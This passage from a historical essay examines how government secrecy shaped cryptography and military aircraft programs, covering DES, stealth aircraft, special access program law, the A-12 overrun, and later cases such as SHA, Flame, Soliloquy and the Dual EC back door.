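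Accounts differ on who made the DES tables, or S-boxes, strong. Coppersmith attributes the design to IBM. But Dickie George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA in the 1970s, said in a 2011 talk, "We had to change the S-boxes" (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). He said the changes made the cipher stronger and denied that there was a trapdoor. Perhaps the NSA found some of IBM's early tables too weak and IBM replaced them, which would roughly fit both accounts.

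George also said that DES ended the NSA's monopoly by giving outsiders a serious cipher to study, and that the agency had "benefitted greatly" from their work. Outside researchers eventually found a more efficient attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis.

### What the Senate committee could check

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed people from the NSA, the National Bureau of Standards, IBM and other organizations, and analyzed more than 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified, but the committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering with the design "in any way". It said IBM had made all the important decisions, although the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

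The committee was well placed to find out who had attended a meeting or approved a decision, but it had little means of judging whether the tables hid a weakness. On that question its summary relied on the NSA's own statement that, to the best of its knowledge, there was none. The committee also consulted scientists, but those outside IBM and the agencies did not know about differential cryptanalysis and so could not test the tables against it. Some participants in a 1976 workshop, which the bureau held to examine the mathematics of DES, had already complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design rules. Branstad, Gait and Katzke's *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (1977) dates the workshop to 21–22 September 1976, while the committee's summary dates it a year later.

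The DES tables were public, so Biham and Shamir could attack them directly, which the committee could not do. They found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. This is strong evidence that nobody had sabotaged the tables, although it came 12 years after the committee's verdict.

The committee's public finding on key length was accurate but left out a lot. According to an internal NSA history declassified decades later, the NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Diffie and Hellman had proposed a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would need to try every key.

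| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | 20 hours |
| 64 bits (IBM's original) | 7 months |

Scientists disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. At another workshop in 1976, most participants expected a machine costing $10 million to $12 million to take between six months and ten years to try every key. The committee said it was "in no position to settle scientific arguments" of this kind, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. That forecast held up, at least in open research, where the first attack faster than trying half the keys was published in the early 1990s.

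The committee's summary did not explain why the NSA might want a shorter key. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was a cipher that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break it. In 1979, however, he had called the allegation that the NSA tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The committee may have covered the 48-bit request in its classified study, but the banks and citizens who would rely on DES could not read that study.

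### The dispute over publication

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that its articles on cryptography might break the law on exporting weapons. *Science* magazine discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which subjects he should avoid, but its staff had refused to tell him.

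Hellman was due to present work with Merkle and another student, Stephen Pohlig, at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publication was legal. The presidential order on classified information did not cover the work, the Atomic Energy Act applied only to nuclear secrets, and a prosecution under the arms export law might well violate the right to free speech. But he warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz also advised against letting the students speak, because they would be harder for the university to defend. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and nobody was prosecuted.

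The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed researchers, but it acknowledged that vague regulations were discouraging research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the NSA imposed a secrecy order in 1978 on University of Wisconsin professor George Davida's application to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order a few months later, after protests.

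Inman wanted a law that would restrict research on cryptography much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information. The NSA's internal history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free trade from military controls and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Inman turned to persuasion instead and arranged for researchers to submit papers to the NSA voluntarily before publication.

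The arrangement resembled Gregory Breit's review of uranium papers in 1940, but Breit dealt with a small group of physicists who feared a German bomb. Cryptographers in the 1980s shared no such fear, and more and more of them worked on commercial products. Inman says the review lasted about ten years before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The NSA also influenced research less visibly, through grants. The committee found that the National Science Foundation had agreed to let the agency review cryptography proposals, but that the agency had not pressed the foundation to refuse them money. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat", which suggests that it would have tried to stop the grant if it had understood. When Adleman applied for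 a grant in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. He protested, fearing that his research would become classified, and the foundation paid for it instead. The committee had recommended that the NSA and the foundation discuss giving the agency a formal role in reviewing cryptography proposals, but it did not ask who would check how the NSA used that role.

The NSA's fears about publication proved exaggerated, at least at first. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods more slowly than the agency had expected, and many users made mistakes that left their messages readable. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same choice again, he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could get strong encryption to companies. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data to show how weak civilian security could harm the military.

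## Stealth aircraft and the law on special access programs, 1975–1994

By the early 1970s, Soviet-made radars and missiles could detect and shoot down American aircraft at long distances. In 1974, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research, began a program to hide aircraft from radar (Westwick 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). The program led to Lockheed's F-117 attack aircraft and Northrop's B-2 bomber. Disputes over the B-2's secrecy and cost then prompted Congress to pass the main law on overseeing special access programs.

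### How to hide an aircraft from radar

An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects a radar's radio waves. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the strength of the returning echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Modest reductions in cross-section therefore achieve little. If a radar can detect a bomber 200 miles away, halving the bomber's cross-section only shortens that distance to 168 miles. DARPA and the Air Force wanted to divide the distance by ten, which meant dividing the cross-section by 10,000.

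Most of the reduction in radar reflections comes from the aircraft's shape. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as a wing and an upright panel, can send waves straight back to the radar, as the corner of a room returns a ball. Designers avoid such corners and tilt the surfaces to reflect the waves elsewhere. They also use materials that turn some of the waves' energy into heat.

Edges are harder to handle because they scatter waves in many directions. The usual calculation of an echo treated each point on the aircraft as part of an endless flat sheet, which gave wrong answers near an edge. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, worked out the extra scattering that an edge causes, which designers could add to the usual calculation. Computers could then estimate the echo of a whole aircraft by treating it as a collection of simple shapes.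 The resulting aircraft were often unstable and needed onboard computers to keep them flying.

### An open theory and a 29-year lead

Ufimtsev published the theory behind stealth in the Soviet Union in 1962, and the US Air Force had an English translation by 1971. The theory had been public for 12 years when the American program began, so the program had no theoretical lead over open research. Ufimtsev had been following unclassified American research on scattering. Northrop's work on applying the theory to aircraft was also unclassified, and the Air Force let Lockheed see it, according to Collier.

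The program started at Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy. The Pentagon made it a special access program in 1976, according to Westwick, or 1977, according to Collier. Soviet officials had already learned of it by 1975 from American trade magazines. The leaks were not always useful to them, since published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square meters to a millionth of a square meter, a difference that would change the distance at which a radar could detect it by a factor of almost 50.

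The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The United States told Britain about it only in late 1985, and the public in November 1988. Russia first flew a stealth fighter, the Su-57, in January 2010, and China's J-20 followed a year later. The United States led by about 29 years in first flights and about 34 years in service, since the J-20 entered service in 2017. The comparison is imprecise because the F-117 attacked ground targets, while the Su-57 and J-20 are fighters.

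The F-117's existence was secret for only its first five years in service, so that secrecy cannot explain most of this lead. Westwick emphasizes how hard the aircraft was to manufacture. Workers had to make its surfaces to unprecedented tolerances, using radar-absorbing materials whose behavior changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Foreign engineers could not learn how to do this from Ufimtsev's work, and the Pentagon kept many of the manufacturing details secret long after 1988. Money also mattered, because Russia cut military spending drastically after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

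### Laser guide stars

Classified researchers had the idea for laser guide stars before open researchers did, but only shortly before. Moving air blurs a telescope's view of stars and of satellites, which the American military wanted to photograph from the ground. A mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second can correct the blur, but the system needs a bright point of light near the target to measure it. Few targets have a bright enough star nearby, but a laser can create an artificial one by lighting up air molecules several miles up or a layer of sodium atoms at about 55 miles.

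Scientists working for the Pentagon secretly came up with the laser guide star in the early 1980s, and an Air Force team in New Mexico tested it in 1983. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, proposed the idea openly in 1985, three or four years after the Pentagon's scientists. American astronomers then began their own experiments but could not read about the military ones.

The Pentagon declassified its guide star work in 1991. By then the Air Force had used guide stars to sharpen telescope images. Astronomers outside the program had not yet done this, so the full length of the Air Force's lead is unknown.

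### How Congress got the B-2's price

Only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs at first, according to Collier. They were leaders of the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown revealed in 1980 that stealth aircraft existed, but his successor, Caspar Weinberger, insisted on keeping the B-2's cost secret. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned Weinberger that the secrecy was eroding support for the bomber.

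The House Armed Services Committee calculated that spending on secret programs rose eightfold between 1981 and 1986 (Maroni, *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, 1989). Much of the money went to the B-2 and a stealthy cruise missile. In 1986 the committee's chairman, Les Aspin, and its senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, wrote to Weinberger asking for basic figures on both. They argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70 percent of special access spending without harming security. Weinberger released some of the figures because he expected to have to do so eventually. Journalists were also investigating, and Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his articles on the secret budget.

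Congress then used its annual defense laws to demand cost information. In December 1987 it declared that publishing the cost and schedule of the B-2, the cruise missile and a Navy attack aircraft, the A-12, would not harm security, and it ordered regular cost reports on all three. In 1988 it required two more reviews of the B-2's cost, one from GAO and one from the Secretary of Defense. Northrop showed the first finished B-2 to the public in November 1988. In December the Air Force published an estimate of $516 million per bomber, which it raised to $532 million six months later. Most of Congress therefore got the price too late to decide whether to develop the aircraft.

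There was still time to decide how many bombers to buy. The Air Force wanted 132, which at $532 million each would have cost about $70 billion. The government settled for 20, at $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion each. Much of the increase in price per bomber came from spreading development costs over fewer aircraft. The end of the Cold War was a strong reason to cut the order, but Congress could hardly have debated the cut in public without a published price.

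### What the law requires

The 1987 law also covered special access programs in general. That year the Defense Investigative Service, which checked contractors' security, reviewed 101 of these programs at 607 contractor sites. It had never inspected a quarter of the contractors' operations and had inspected another quarter only once. The House committee said the review had found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. A Pentagon official called the committee's claim "completely wrong".

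Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* contains the resulting rules, with later amendments. The Secretary of Defense has to send the defense committees:

- a report by 1 March each year on the total budget request for special access programs, with each program's purpose, milestones, past costs and expected costs;
- a report by 1 February each year that justifies every new program and lists existing ones with similar technology or missions;
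- a notice, normally 14 days in advance, of any plan to declassify a program or change its classification.

Since October 1991 the Pentagon has also had to notify the committees of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it.

To waive reporting on a SAP, the Secretary must decide case by case that reporting the information would harm national security. He must then give the information and his reasons to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. In 1987, these were eight people. A 1990 amendment added the full appropriations committees, so the law now covers up to 12 posts, although one person can hold two of them. A note in the U.S. Code lists the two annual reports among those that a 2016 law was to end in December 2021, but Congress may have extended them since.

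People with access to the programs tended to think oversight worked. Aspin said the system had "worked reasonably well", and some cleared committee staff told Maroni that they examined secret programs more closely than ordinary ones. Maroni pointed out that nobody outside the process could verify this. Collier sees the reporting rules as evidence that oversight and secrecy can coexist, and draws lessons from them for military AI such as Project Maven, which began by analyzing drone video. The A-12 is a harder test of the rules than the B-2, because Congress had specifically required cost reports on the A-12 and still received bad information.

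### The A-12

In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a contract to develop the A-12, a stealthy bomber for aircraft carriers, and to deliver eight test aircraft. The A-12 had been a special access program from the start. The two companies would have to pay any costs above the contract's price ceiling of $4.777 billion. The table uses figures from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

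| Date | Who made the estimate | Cost above the ceiling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | $200 million | The Navy kept reporting that costs would stay below the ceiling |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million | The comptroller's office withdrew its draft after senior officials objected |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion | Senior officials treated it as one risk among others |
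| June 1990 | The two companies | More than they could absorb | The Navy began an inquiry |
| December 1990 | The Navy's A-12 office | $2.7 billion | The Navy cancelled the contract the next month |

Christle's office normally checked the costs of large contracts, but because of secrecy it had no access to the A-12 until 26 March 1990, according to *The A-12 Cost Overrun* by Abba (2026), who worked for Christle at the time. On the day the office got access, an analyst there reported that the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the companies' monthly cost reports with those from earlier aircraft and reached his billion-dollar estimate within a day or two.

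John Betti, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, heard the estimate on 4 April. He did not pursue it because it was so far from the Navy's figures and because he saw Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the program only because the secrecy rules had kept him out, which also delayed his warning.

Betti telephoned the companies instead. General Dynamics admitted that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, while McDonnell Douglas said they would stay below it. On 26 April Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would continue and reported no serious obstacle. The Navy ordered six more aircraft on 31 May for about $1.2 billion, and the companies disclosed the overrun the next day.

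Secrecy rules also gave General Dynamics control over its overseers' notes. In January 1990 Pentagon cost experts visited its Texas plant and had to leave their notes there for a security check. One set went missing, and the company then decided that the notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that let a contractor take charge of such notes.

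But people with full access had seen the problem months before Christle. The Navy's inquiry found that the companies' cost systems worked well and that analysts had read the data correctly. Managers ignored the analysts, and one admiral held back bad figures to avoid distracting a superior from approving the next stage, according to Abba. The companies had a financial reason for optimism, because admitting a loss would have reduced their monthly payments. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid them by $227 million, which the Navy said it recovered.

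The aircraft was also heavier than the contract allowed, but inside the Pentagon this was less of a secret than the cost problem. The Navy told the inspector general that it had thoroughly briefed senior officials on the weight increase and that they had "reluctantly accepted" it.

The inspector general eventually had some effect. After an inquiry that began in June 1990 at Representative Andy Ireland's request, the inspector general concluded that Betti had not been skeptical enough. Betti resigned two days after the inspector general testified to Congress. The inspector general also advised cancelling the contract, and the Navy did so on 7 January 1991. No A-12 ever flew, though the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991).

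The companies argued in court that the Navy had withheld stealth knowledge they needed. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide whether this was true without exposing state secrets, so neither side could win money from the other over the claim.

### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a secret plan for a nuclear-powered rocket that would carry missile interceptors. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists came to believe that the military was hiding it mostly to avoid public controversy. In 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed that the department had overclassified the program, which had limited the debate on missile defense, according to FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006).

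The Pentagon was also studying nuclear rockets for long-range missiles, according to *Nuclear Rocket Redux*, a critical 1991 newsletter article from the Federation of American Scientists. This was likely to cause controversy. One safety proposal for a test flight was to destroy the reactor in midair by pulling out all its control rods. According to the article, this would have violated official American policy and United Nations guidelines.

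Even after the 1987 law, the Pentagon gave Congress only partial briefings on Timber Wind, and the top staff of the House Armed Services Committee were not on the access list. In 1991 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon was using "umbrella" programs to hide how many special access programs it had. The committee also blamed the growth in the number of these programs for management failures such as the A-12, and threatened to cut off their funding. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that it would, noting that the Senate had just proposed a large increase for Timber Wind.

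Timber Wind never flew, and the government ended the work in 1994. The Pentagon tightened its supervision of special access programs. GAO's *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased* reports that inspectors general and the armed forces' auditors were also examining more of them. It attributes the Pentagon's changes to pressure from Congress and other outsiders.

### Does secrecy turn technical disputes into political ones?

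Missile defense was also the main example in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a research laboratory. Kantrowitz argued that secrecy slows military technology in peacetime. New ideas, he wrote, usually win support outside an organization before its leaders accept them, and secrecy makes that much harder. It also protects "cherished errors", his term for mistakes that powerful people have reasons not to correct. Critics in open science attack such errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the side with more political strength wins, even if everyone uses scientific language.

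Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most damage in projects that attempt a large advance, because these make the most mistakes. He also expected the damage to grow as people learned to use secrecy to protect their careers. He thought an organization set up in an emergency might do well for a while because its members brought better habits with them, and he explained the successes of the Second World War this way. He offered few detailed cases and admitted that researchers like him were biased toward openness.

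The A-12 fits much of this. The low cost estimate was an error that survived because senior people preferred it. The comptroller's staff withdrew their higher figure after the Secretary of the Navy and Betti disagreed with it, though nobody had shown it to be wrong. But the dispute was more about money than technology, and secrecy was not essential to it. Abba describes the late discovery of overruns as a recurring problem across the Pentagon, including in non-secret programs. The A-12 suggests that secrecy makes this problem harder to correct.

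Stealth is hard to reconcile with Kantrowitz's argument. Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section 10,000-fold was a very large advance, yet Lockheed's prototype first flew only 20 months after its contract, and the F-117 only 31 months after its own. Westwick thinks secrecy helped by keeping away auditors, procurement officers and most of Congress, which resembles Joseph and Poznansky's explanation of how secrecy protects risky ideas. Kantrowitz's exception for new organizations does not apply, because the Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that developed the F-117, had been building secret aircraft since before the U-2.

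Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's Skunk Works, and other veterans there mistakenly insisted that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape. This had held back the company's earlier work on stealth. Managers overcame their resistance by putting radar experts in charge. Northrop gave its aerodynamicists more influence and lost the contest that led to the F-117.

That contest probably explains much of the difference from the A-12. The Air Force could measure the radar echo from a model aircraft at a test range in New Mexico, and senior engineers could not dispute the result for long. The A-12's final cost could only be forecast, so managers could choose the estimate they preferred until the actual costs came in. Stealth also drew on about 20 years of research into radar scattering, much of it done at universities and open to criticism before the secret program began.

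DARPA kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams apart, but its managers liked a Lockheed proposal for a flying wing, an aircraft without a separate body or tail. They dropped hints about it to Northrop, which later used the idea for the B-2. Under strict secrecy, the B-2 might have had a different shape. Secrecy added perhaps 15 percent to the bomber's cost and put a barrier between its designers and the people building it.

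Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for small, open research programs on the same subjects as secret ones, run separately so that they could not reveal decisions made in the secret ones. He pointed to cryptography, where a few mathematicians without access to secrets had worried the NSA. Such a program might have helped with Timber Wind, because outside scientists could have studied whether a nuclear rocket was safe without seeing the military's design. It would have done little for the A-12, because the evidence was in the companies' monthly cost reports, and finding it required an analyst with access to them.

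## How the secret lead in cryptography shrank, 1990–2026

In 1990, a year after Kantrowitz praised outside cryptographers, Biham and Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis. The NSA had known of it for at least 16 years, one of its longest known leads. Cases revealed since then suggest that intelligence agencies' lead in mathematical ideas fell to a few years at most. The agencies still had the money to carry out attacks that academics could only describe on paper, and influence over the standards that everyone else used.

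### Ciphers and hash functions of the 1990s

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which exploits slight biases in the tables of a cipher such as DES. In one DES table, a certain input bit should match the parity of the four output bits (1 if they contain an odd number of 1s, otherwise 0) for about 32 of the 64 possible inputs, but it matches for only 12. By linking such biases from round to round, an attacker with enough messages can work out parts of the key. Matsui's attack needed about 2<sup>43</sup> messages, a sixteenth as many as the best differential attack, and the attacker only had to know the messages, whereas the differential attack required choosing them. In 1994 he used his attack to recover a DES key in 50 days on twelve workstations.

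The designers of DES had chosen its tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, but apparently not linear cryptanalysis. The NSA may not have known the linear method in the 1970s, or it may have known and kept quiet, which would fit its wish for a cipher that a determined government could break. Nobody outside the agency can tell which, so we can't use this case to measure its lead. One clue had been public since 1985, when Shamir pointed out the lopsided table.

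The NSA was clearly ahead on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so nobody should be able to produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. The government adopted the NSA's Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) in 1993 and replaced it in April 1995 with a version that added one small step. The NSA said that this corrected a weakness but did not say what the weakness was.

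In August 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, presented an attack on the original SHA that was about half a million times faster than trying files at random. The attack did not work on the repaired version, so the NSA was at least three years and four months ahead. The NSA is unlikely to have issued the original standard knowing of the weakness, so its lead was probably not much more than five years. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues found a theoretical attack on the repaired version too.

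Skipjack was a secret NSA cipher for the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority recover the key. The government let five outside experts study Skipjack, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. After the NSA declassified the cipher in June 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. They could not extend it to the full cipher, so the NSA had either judged very precisely how many rounds it needed or been lucky.

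The Clipper chip had a much simpler flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that police could use to find the key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average. The user then had strong encryption that police could not decrypt. The experts' published report had covered only the cipher, so this flaw was outside its scope.

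### The collision attack in Flame

In May 2012 security researchers reported finding Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the United States and Israel had developed it together. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. Its makers had obtained the signature through a collision in MD5, an older hash function.

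Open researchers already knew how to create MD5 collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash. Wang's team published the first ones in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues devised a more dangerous attack, which let the attacker choose a different beginning for each file. They released their program in June 2009, and Flame's makers seem to have run their own attack in February 2010. Stevens found that Flame's attack was an unpublished variant. His institute in Amsterdam, CWI, said that designing it had "required world-class cryptanalysis" and that work on it might have begun before June 2009.

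In a closer and less flattering study, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from the one certificate that survived. They estimated that each collision took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, roughly 27 times as much computation as the best published attack. Flame's makers had started from Wang's published results, and Fillinger and Stevens saw "no indications at all of superior techniques". The makers could have been holding back better methods, but then they could have used Stevens's public program and revealed nothing about their own abilities.

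Flame is therefore not evidence of a lead in ideas. Its makers succeeded because Microsoft overlooked one licensing service when it stopped using MD5 for most signatures. According to CWI, any knowledgeable attacker could have done the same from June 2009.

### Soliloquy

GCHQ got ahead of academics in attacking a new kind of encryption. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will be able to break the public-key methods of the 1970s, so cryptographers have been designing replacements. In 2007 GCHQ secretly designed one called Soliloquy. Its public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The private key is a short "generator" that produces the whole grid. Countless longer generators produce the same grid but can't be used to read messages.

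An attacker can break Soliloquy by finding any generator and then reducing it to the short one. Academics were working out how a quantum computer could find a generator, but the known methods for reducing it became impractically slow as the number of dimensions grew. GCHQ's mathematicians noticed that, for their chosen family of lattices, a well-known formula supplies what an attacker needs to reduce a generator quickly. They developed the attack between 2010 and 2013 and cancelled the scheme, according to The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive*.

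The attack also mattered outside GCHQ. Bernstein (2015), in *Soliloquy*, found no relevant difference between GCHQ's encryption scheme and one that two academics, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren, had published in 2010. Chris Peikert, another cryptographer, wrote in reply that he, Bernstein and "nearly every other expert in the area" had overlooked how much a short generator helps an attacker. Several experts had considered the reduction technique for a related problem and given up on it.

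GCHQ disclosed the attack in October 2014. By then academics had published the main quantum part and lacked only the observation about reducing the generator. Bernstein (2022) accused GCHQ of suppressing the attack until the public had nearly caught up, and noted that it had never explained the timing. He also thought outsiders could have missed the last piece for many years. Because GCHQ published before anyone else found that piece, the estimate of its idea lead, about one to four years, is a minimum.

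| Idea | Known in secret | Known openly | Idea lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Linear cryptanalysis | Unknown | 1993 | Unknown |
| Weakness in the first SHA | By April 1995 | August 1998 | At least 3 years 4 months |
| Flexible MD5 collisions, used in Flame | By February 2010 | 2007 | None shown |
| Attack on Soliloquy | 2010–2013 | October 2014, from GCHQ | At least 1–4 years |

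Most academic lattice schemes were safe from GCHQ's attack. As Peikert pointed out, their designers had proved that breaking them would be at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of a more general lattice problem. The practice of proving this protected most open designs from an attack that academics did not know about. It would also have discouraged work on Soliloquy, which had no such proof and on which GCHQ had spent years.

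### The Dual EC back door

Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers for keys. The NSA designed a method of generating them, called Dual EC, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, adopted in June 2006. The numbers from Ana and Ben's key exchange can also illustrate how its back door worked.

- The standard specifies two public numbers, 5 and 6. A user's computer starts with a secret number, such as 7.
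- The computer raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 17 and outputs the remainder, 10.
- It raises 6 to the power of 7, divides by 17 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret number.
- The designer chose 6 because it is the remainder when 5 cubed is divided by 17. The designer cubes the output, 10, divides by 17 and also gets 14.

The designer now knows the computer's secret number and can predict everything it generates afterwards. Someone who does not know the link between 5 and 6 would have to work backwards, which is impractical when the numbers are large. Dual EC replaced these remainders with points on an elliptic curve. The points are solutions to an equation, and they are easy to combine but very hard to separate again. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (Shumow and Ferguson, 2007) explained that Dual EC also removed 16 bits from each output. An attacker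 with the designer's secret could fill them in by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

Outsiders discovered this quickly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) dates the first public presentation of the method to July 2004. Two researchers at Certicom, a cryptography company, had found the attack by January 2005. Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, reported it to a standards committee later that year, and he and Shumow announced it publicly in August 2007. NIST did not withdraw the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

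NIST was poorly placed to check the NSA's work. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked where the second public number in Dual EC had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at NIST's workshop, replied that the number could have been generated in a way that ruled out a hidden link, but that the NSA had rejected the idea. He added, "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". In notes on a draft, Kelsey admitted that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from Johnson, another colleague or "one of the NSA guys". In 1978 the Senate committee that investigated DES also had to rely on the NSA's word about the mathematics.

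Experts had dismissed Dual EC by the end of 2007, but companies went on shipping it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the software company RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) reports that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a program to make commercial systems easier to exploit.

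Outsiders found the trick within months of seeing the design, so the NSA's mathematical lead in this case was tiny. The agency's influence over NIST and its payment to a supplier kept the back door in use for at least six more years.

### Breaking shared primes

Some attacks are public knowledge but too expensive for almost anyone to carry out. Ana and Ben agreed on the prime number 17, but real systems use primes hundreds of digits long. Because the prime does not have to be secret, millions of computers share the same few. Most of the work of breaking a key exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and then break each conversation that uses the prime with fairly little extra computation.

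Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, tested this on 512-bit primes, which were left over from American limits on exported encryption. They also estimated that a government that completed the preparatory work for ten of the 1,024-bit primes in common use could read the traffic of about 66 percent of one common type of virtual private network, which carries private traffic over the internet, and 26 percent of servers that use SSH, a system for remote logins. *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, an essay about the same research, estimated that a machine able to break one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars.

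Adrian and colleagues thought that leaked documents suggested the NSA might already be doing this. The documents do not prove it, and the agency could have got into private networks by other means, such as stealing keys. If the NSA did build such a machine, it had no lead in ideas, because the mathematics came from open journals. It would have had a lead in deployed equipment, because no private customer would have paid for the machine. Spy satellites were so far ahead of commercial ones for the same reason. Outsiders cannot say how long the NSA's lead would have been.

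### What insiders and outsiders thought

The NSA was worried about public competition before most of these cases. *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (Blaze, 2008) describes a partly declassified agency paper from the winter of 1989 on whether to share codebreaking technology with other countries. The paper was written as an imaginary dialogue between a "liberal", who favored sharing, and a "conservative", who opposed it. Both accepted that public expertise was growing fast. The conservative was reassured mainly by how slowly people outside the agency put good ideas into use, and the Dual EC case later supported this view.

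Blaze found the evidence on the NSA's lead mixed. DES and Skipjack suggested that the agency had remarkably sophisticated tools, while the mistakes in SHA and Clipper suggested that it might not be much better than its competitors. He suspected that academics had become serious rivals in cryptography, and that the NSA's large advantage was in collecting signals, for example in making sense of an unfamiliar radio transmission, which few civilians have any reason to study.

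Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA, said at a conference in 2010 that the agency's lead had been huge in the 1980s but was now only "a handful of years", according to Pickens in *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*. He said the agency was still ahead because "We cheat." Its researchers could read academic papers but kept their own work secret. Shamir, who was on the same panel, objected that the NSA had declassified the titles of papers in its technical journals up to 1983 and none of them mentioned public-key encryption. Snow answered that people who develop an idea separately may give it a different name.

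Snow's answer has some support, since GCHQ called its version "non-secret encryption" and had told its allies about it. But the answer shows only that Shamir's test was weak, not that the NSA was ahead. Snow's estimate fits the SHA and Soliloquy cases, though it came from a former official whose evidence was secret. Even very old evidence is slow to emerge. The NSA released its history of codebreaking mathematics from 1937 to 1987 in 2019 and again in 2025, and Schneier (2025) noted in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"* that the newer version still has "a lot of redactions".

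### The elliptic-curve seeds

Dual EC deepened an older suspicion about the elliptic curves that the NSA had supplied for a digital signature standard of 2000. Part of each curve's equation came from running an unexplained number, called a seed, through SHA-1, the repaired version of SHA. This procedure prevents a designer from aiming for a particular curve, but the designer can still try one seed after another. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could expect to find one in about a million attempts.

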